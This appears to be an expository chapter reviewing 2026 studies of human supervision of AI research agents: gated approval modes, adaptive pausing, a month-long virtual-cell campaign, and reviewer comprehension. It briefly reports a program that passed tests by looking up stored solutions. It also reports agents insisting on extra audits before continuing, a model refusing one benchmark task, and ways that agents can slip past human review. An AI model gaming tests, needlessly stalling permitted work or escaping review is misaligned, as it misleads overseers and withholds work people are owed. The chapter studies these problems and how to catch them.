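Making an action reversible often takes little work, and the agent can then proceed without waiting for approval. It can work on a copy of the dataset, write an announcement without sending it, or test a new model in an isolated environment. When approval is still necessary, the reviewer should consider whether the action could do lasting harm, not whether it will raise the score, so that the agent can still try designs that look worse at first.

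## What studies of human input to research agents found

The theory of gates is based on simulated firms, whose reviewers never get tired and usually make no mistakes. During 2026, several groups recorded what happened when people gave input to real research agents. Most groups studied a single campaign or ran each condition once, so chance could explain many of the differences they found.

### Seven levels of supervision

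*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of supervising a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The system worked on ten machine-learning topics, once under each type of supervision. Papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or higher counted as acceptance.

| Mode | Where human input came in | Valid runs | Average quality | Accepted, of 10 topics |
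|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
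| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 25% for Full-Auto, 50% for Step-by-Step and 87.5% for CoPilot. These rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper, whereas the last column counts all ten topics. Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input at important decisions consistently beats both full autonomy and approval at every step.

One topic shows how good input can help. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding out part of the data. Running alone, it tested eight methods and reported a bias of exactly zero for all of them. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run still produced a paper, which scored 4. Another check, meant to catch invented numbers, passed the paper because the zeros were real outputs. In CoPilot mode, the guidance was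 to make sure the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8.

Liu and colleagues used scripted interventions rather than live reviewers, so there was no waiting time and no reviewer fatigue or distraction. The script for the cross-validation topic named the fault that ruined the automatic run, which a live reviewer might not have foreseen. The scoring may not have been independent either, because the scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own final quality check, one of the stages where CoPilot received guidance.

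The result for Step-by-Step is also hard to interpret. Every mode supposedly received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have received all of CoPilot's guidance plus 17 more interventions, mostly bare approvals. It's hard to see why adding bare approvals would lower a paper's quality by two points. If Step-by-Step received bare approvals where CoPilot received advice, the comparison tests the effect of advice rather than the number of interventions. The counts are also uncertain, since Liu and colleagues report 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their table, but 19 and 29 in their text.

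Repeated runs also vary a lot. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the automatic mode three times per topic and kept the best result. These best results averaged 5.62 for quality, higher than every supervised mode except CoPilot. Keeping the highest of three scores inflates the average, and the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, each extra run costs only $3 to $15 and needs no human attention.

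The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that specific advice about the experiment and its interpretation can improve a paper. It doesn't show that fewer interventions are better, because three of the modes had only three interventions each and scored between 4.28 and 5.08.

*PaperClaw* (2026) found no advantage for human guidance when the automatic run went well. A guided paper and an automatic one both scored 7.0, although they were on different topics. Another automatic run, which stalled before measuring anything, scored 3.0. These few papers suggest that guidance mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail.

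### Letting the system decide when to ask

CoPilot also included a mechanism called SmartPause, which works like this:

1. At each stage, the system estimates how uncertain it is.
2. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system stops and presents the decision to the researcher.
3. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past answers. The system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it, and less often where the researcher nearly always approves.

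CoPilot combined these pauses with six fixed points, so how much the pauses contributed is unknown. In principle, an agent that is confidently wrong will not pause, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will teach the system to stop pausing for review.

The second weakness resembles the hot stove effect. When the system rarely asks about a stage, the researcher has few chances to overrule it there, so the system gets little evidence that it should ask more often. An overseer could correct for this by reviewing a small random sample of the decisions the system made alone.

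### A month of steering by a live researcher

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, kept a full record of a live researcher steering a group of agents. They developed the system themselves and had no unsteered campaign to compare with the steered one.

The task was the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition to predict how human cells respond when biologists turn down the activity of a single gene. Teams had to predict the responses for 300 genes in cell lines for which they had no such measurements. An official score of 0 corresponds to predicting the same average response for every gene, and 1 to repeating the real experiment. Each team could get only two official scores a day.

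Several agents searched for better models in parallel. A general assistant, based on Claude Opus 5, launched their runs, read their logs and talked to the researcher. Over 34 days, the agents ran and locally scored 4,550 experiments, and the team obtained 47 official scores. The official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, which took the team from the equivalent of 608th place to 123rd out of 1,458. On a final blind test with new cell lines, the team's entry scored 0.2199 and came 102nd of 807. The campaign cost an estimated $7,703.

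#### Rebuilding the proxy

With nearly 100 local experiments for every official score, the result depended heavily on the local proxy. Each version held back some public cell data from training and tested the agents' predictions on it. The main versions were:

| In use from | Data held back | Correlation with the official score |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Two cell lines similar to the training data | 0.24 |
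| Day 2 | A stem-cell line unlike the training data | 0.79 |
| Day 17 | The same line, with noisier measurements | 0.88 |
| Day 28 (an additional check) | Nine lines, each held back in turn | 0.76 |

The first version of the proxy gave scores about three times too high because its cell lines were too easy to predict. The third version was prompted by an entry that gained 0.0115 officially on Day 16 after losing 0.010 on the proxy. The assistant found that the stem-cell data contained about 54,000 counted molecules per cell, while the official data contained about 20,000 and were therefore noisier. It randomly discarded counts from the stem-cell data until the two matched, and the proxy then ranked four earlier entries in their official order.

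Another repair concerned one of the six metrics in the score. This metric gave 0 to any prediction whose error exceeded a fixed limit, as all the early entries did. The agents were in effect searching flat ground, since they could reduce the error considerably without changing the score. On Day 5, the researcher pointed out that the metric was always 0. The system then added the raw error as a separate objective, which gave the search a slope to follow. On Day 9, it produced the largest gain of the campaign, 0.0448, about a third of the total rise.

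A high correlation over a month of steady progress doesn't show that the proxy was reliable for small changes. The first version matched the direction of the official change in 2 of 6 comparisons, and the last version did so in 7 of 10. Late in the campaign, several changes improved the local score by up to 0.0032 but worsened the official score. By then the agents had tried about 100 variants on the same held-back data, so the best local score was partly due to luck.

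#### A week with one official score

After the Day 9 entry, a week passed without a new best result. The team obtained only one official score in that time, because every submission needed the researcher's approval and the agents held candidates back until one looked clearly better. The agents still ran several hundred local experiments that week.

This week may be an exception to the models of gates, in which approvals do the least harm when a search has stalled. The proxy was misjudging an important kind of improvement, and only official scores could reveal that. The approval rule limited those scores, which probably made it harder to find out why the search had stalled. However, Wang and colleagues can't show that more submissions would have shortened the plateau, because it ended after the assistant had also studied the official grader's source code.

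On Day 21, the researcher made it a standing rule to use both daily submissions, and the assistant began launching new runs without waiting for approval. The share of time with a run in progress rose from 76% in the 13 days before to 96% in the 13 days after. A major software update came on the same day, so the earlier gaps can't all be attributed to waiting for approval. Entries that the team expected to be improvements set a new best at a similar rate before the rule (10 of 15) and after it (13 of 21).

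#### Reading results and proposing methods

The researcher typed 302 messages to the assistant, of which 178 steered the work. The steering messages had a median length of ten words and totaled fewer than 100 words a day. Wang and colleagues sorted the messages by hand and traced what followed the ten interventions they judged most important.

They conclude that interpreting official results helped more than proposing methods. The remark about the metric stuck at 0 came before the largest gain. On Day 12, the researcher noticed two days without progress and asked the assistant to read more widely. This led the assistant to the grader's source code and to a series of changes that raised the score by 0.0191. On Day 28, the researcher recommended a published method, which passed all four local tests but lowered the official score by 0.0054.

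This makes sense in landscape terms, because a new method is one more configuration to try, and the agents were already trying more than 100 a day. A correction to the score changes which configurations look good, so it affects every later experiment.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, however, because part of the Day 9 entry's gain came from a technical suggestion. On Day 6, the researcher suggested generative models, which led to a component that every later entry used. The Day 9 entry used both this component and the repaired score, and we can't separate their contributions with only one campaign and ten chosen interventions.

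#### Which instructions lasted

The researcher stated six operational rules on a single day, and they held afterward. One prohibited submitting entries that nobody had requested, and another required keeping each run's state on network storage. A program can check whether an agent has obeyed rules like these.

The researcher had to keep repeating instructions about how to spend effort. The researcher asked the system 14 times to use idle GPUs, including four times after the assistant had built a job queue for that purpose, and about 13 times to keep exploring after a local success. The number of steering messages per 0.01 of improvement rose from about 11.5 early in the campaign to 19.1 at the end, partly because gains became smaller.

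Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, found a similar split when agents spent about two weeks studying copper-zinc alloy surfaces. They counted 16 human interventions in a run with 13,679 tool calls. Nine were approvals or other decisions about which direction the research should take, and two changed its goals. When people corrected a technical fault, the system saved the correction as a reusable skill, and the fault never recurred. These results also come from a single run. In the ten-week architecture study, Safdar and Saadeldin also intervened during a plateau, asking their agent to prioritize structural ideas over new settings.

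Frequent reminders to explore did not prevent the cell campaign from settling on one design. All 40 new entries after the baseline descended from that design, although the agents tried many more families of ideas in the second half of the campaign than in the first. Any alternative had to beat a carefully tuned design by at least 0.005 within its first few attempts. Wang and colleagues recommend giving new directions a protected period of tuning before that comparison, much like a bounded excursion.

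The agents could also make progress without human input. Almost three quarters of running time fell in stretches of more than six hours without a human message. During the longest stretch, about 21 hours, the agents completed 259 evaluations and assembled the entry that set a new official best the next day.

### People who removed checks

Human input can also mean telling agents to do less checking. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight trials in which agents developed algorithms for designing computer chips. One faculty member and seven students supervised the agents, often on topics the supervisors knew little about. The supervisors set a demanding goal, had a separate evaluator judge the results, and let the agents choose their methods.

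In a project on simplifying logic circuits, 4 of 16 selected interventions cut back reviews or procedures. For example, the supervisors told agents to raise only important issues in reviews, and dropped a rule that a theoretical task had to begin with experiments. Agents had sometimes treated one more audit as a condition for continuing the research. Relatedly, agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

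Zhu and colleagues selected the episodes, so 4 in 16 isn't a rate. They also didn't run the same project with the extra checks left in. They cite a more controlled result from software engineering, in which encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests increased its output by 19.8%, but it still solved 359 of 500 tasks.

Some checks were very valuable. In one trial, agents looking for a good way to connect points on a chip proposed a guarantee, which a counterexample then refuted. The agents found a working construction 53 minutes later. In another trial, a program passed hundreds of tests by looking up stored solutions. The tests confirmed that the circuits worked, but not that the program could optimize a new one. Testing it on inputs missing from its archive revealed the lookup.

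Zhu and colleagues suggest judging a check by whether its result could change the next decision. If an agent will continue the same way whatever an audit finds, the audit wastes time. This criterion suits checks on research quality better than checks for safety, because a safety check that changes nothing 99 times may still be worth running if it stops one irreversible action.

The supervisors' technical advice had mixed results here too. Their suggestion to evaluate circuit changes in batches led to a faster tool, but their suggestion to add more physical detail to another tool did not improve its results.

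### Models that choose experiments better than experts

If people's technical suggestions are hit and miss, an agent may do better choosing its own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. They separated the choice of experiments from the programming:

1. A researcher, who is either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words.
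2. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) and reports the results. It doesn't know whether the researcher is human.
3. The researcher reads the report and chooses the next experiment.
4. The attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They calculated a model's compute multiplier by dividing the compute used in that attempt by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 GPU hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

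Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model had a clear advantage of uncertain size. For Claude Fable 5.1, the multiplier was about 1.7 and the interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months.

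The tasks favoured agents in some respects, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. The experts also could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed Opus 5.5's result.

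On problems like these, having a person approve each experiment is hard to justify as a way to get better results, because the reviewer would add delay and often replace a good choice with a worse one. In the cell campaign, the researcher seemed to help by noticing that part of the score was uninformative. TasteVal doesn't test that kind of input, because its designers had already checked the scores for its tasks.

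The evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

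Zhong and colleagues' study of research proposals is an exception to the finding that models are better at methods than at goals. In that study, models matched human communities in broad direction but fell well short on concrete approaches. However, its measure rewards resemblance to what people later published, while TasteVal rewards results. A model that found an effective approach no human group pursued would do badly on Zhong and colleagues' measure and well on TasteVal.

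### What scientists want to keep under their control

Scientists have reasons to stay involved even when an agent would choose better experiments. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to hand over repetitive work, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures.

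The scientists wanted to be able to verify how an agent had reached its result, including which sources it left out, whether it followed the method they had asked for, and which files it opened. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them.

Some concerns were about scientists' own learning. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the person responsible has learned nothing from it. The interviewees were seventeen people from an existing network, so they can't represent all scientists, and their preferences don't show what makes research go better.

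Several of these wishes can be met without approving each experiment in advance. A complete log lets a scientist check later which files an agent opened, and technical limits can keep the agent out of confidential ones. Accountability is harder to establish afterwards, because the person who signs a paper needs to understand it well enough to defend it.

### Whether reviewers understand what they approve

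None of these studies measured how well human reviewers understood the work they approved. In the cell campaign, the agents ran about 134 local experiments a day. Spending two minutes on each would have taken the researcher about four and a half hours a day, so the researcher had to rely on summaries. These also became harder to use as the assistant's file of lessons grew from about 2,000 words to 4,050. The assistant usually added corrections as new entries without removing the old ones, so a reader had to work out which lessons still applied.

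The team had little experience in modelling cells, but it still steered the campaign to a respectable result because the official grader independently assessed work that the team might not have been able to judge itself. That is also why a ten-word question about a metric could be useful. Without such a grader, a reviewer has to judge the reasoning, which takes much longer.

Zhu and colleagues reconstructed the proof behind their agents' connection method after the agents found it. They warn that a plausible argument may take hours to reconstruct, and that working out what it adds can take longer. They give the example of a two-day workshop where 30 mathematicians refereed AI solutions to research problems. Some solutions took hours to decipher.

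AI reviewers can take over part of this work. In Fei and colleagues' alloy study, a draft paper claimed that the shape of the metal surface reversed the effect of a molecule called formate. An AI auditor noticed that the two surfaces also differed in how much formate covered them. New calculations with the same coverage on both surfaces showed the claim was wrong. But an overseer who relies on such an auditor needs to know how often it misses errors.

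Fei and colleagues tested their system on eight small cases, half of which contained planted flaws. It passed all four sound cases and caught all four flaws. A language model without tools caught two of the flaws and rejected every sound case. Overseers could test human reviewers in the same way, by occasionally adding a proposal with a known flaw to the queue and recording whether the reviewer finds it. They would have to withdraw these proposals before an agent acted on them. A few cases give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who misses a quarter of such flaws will still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time.
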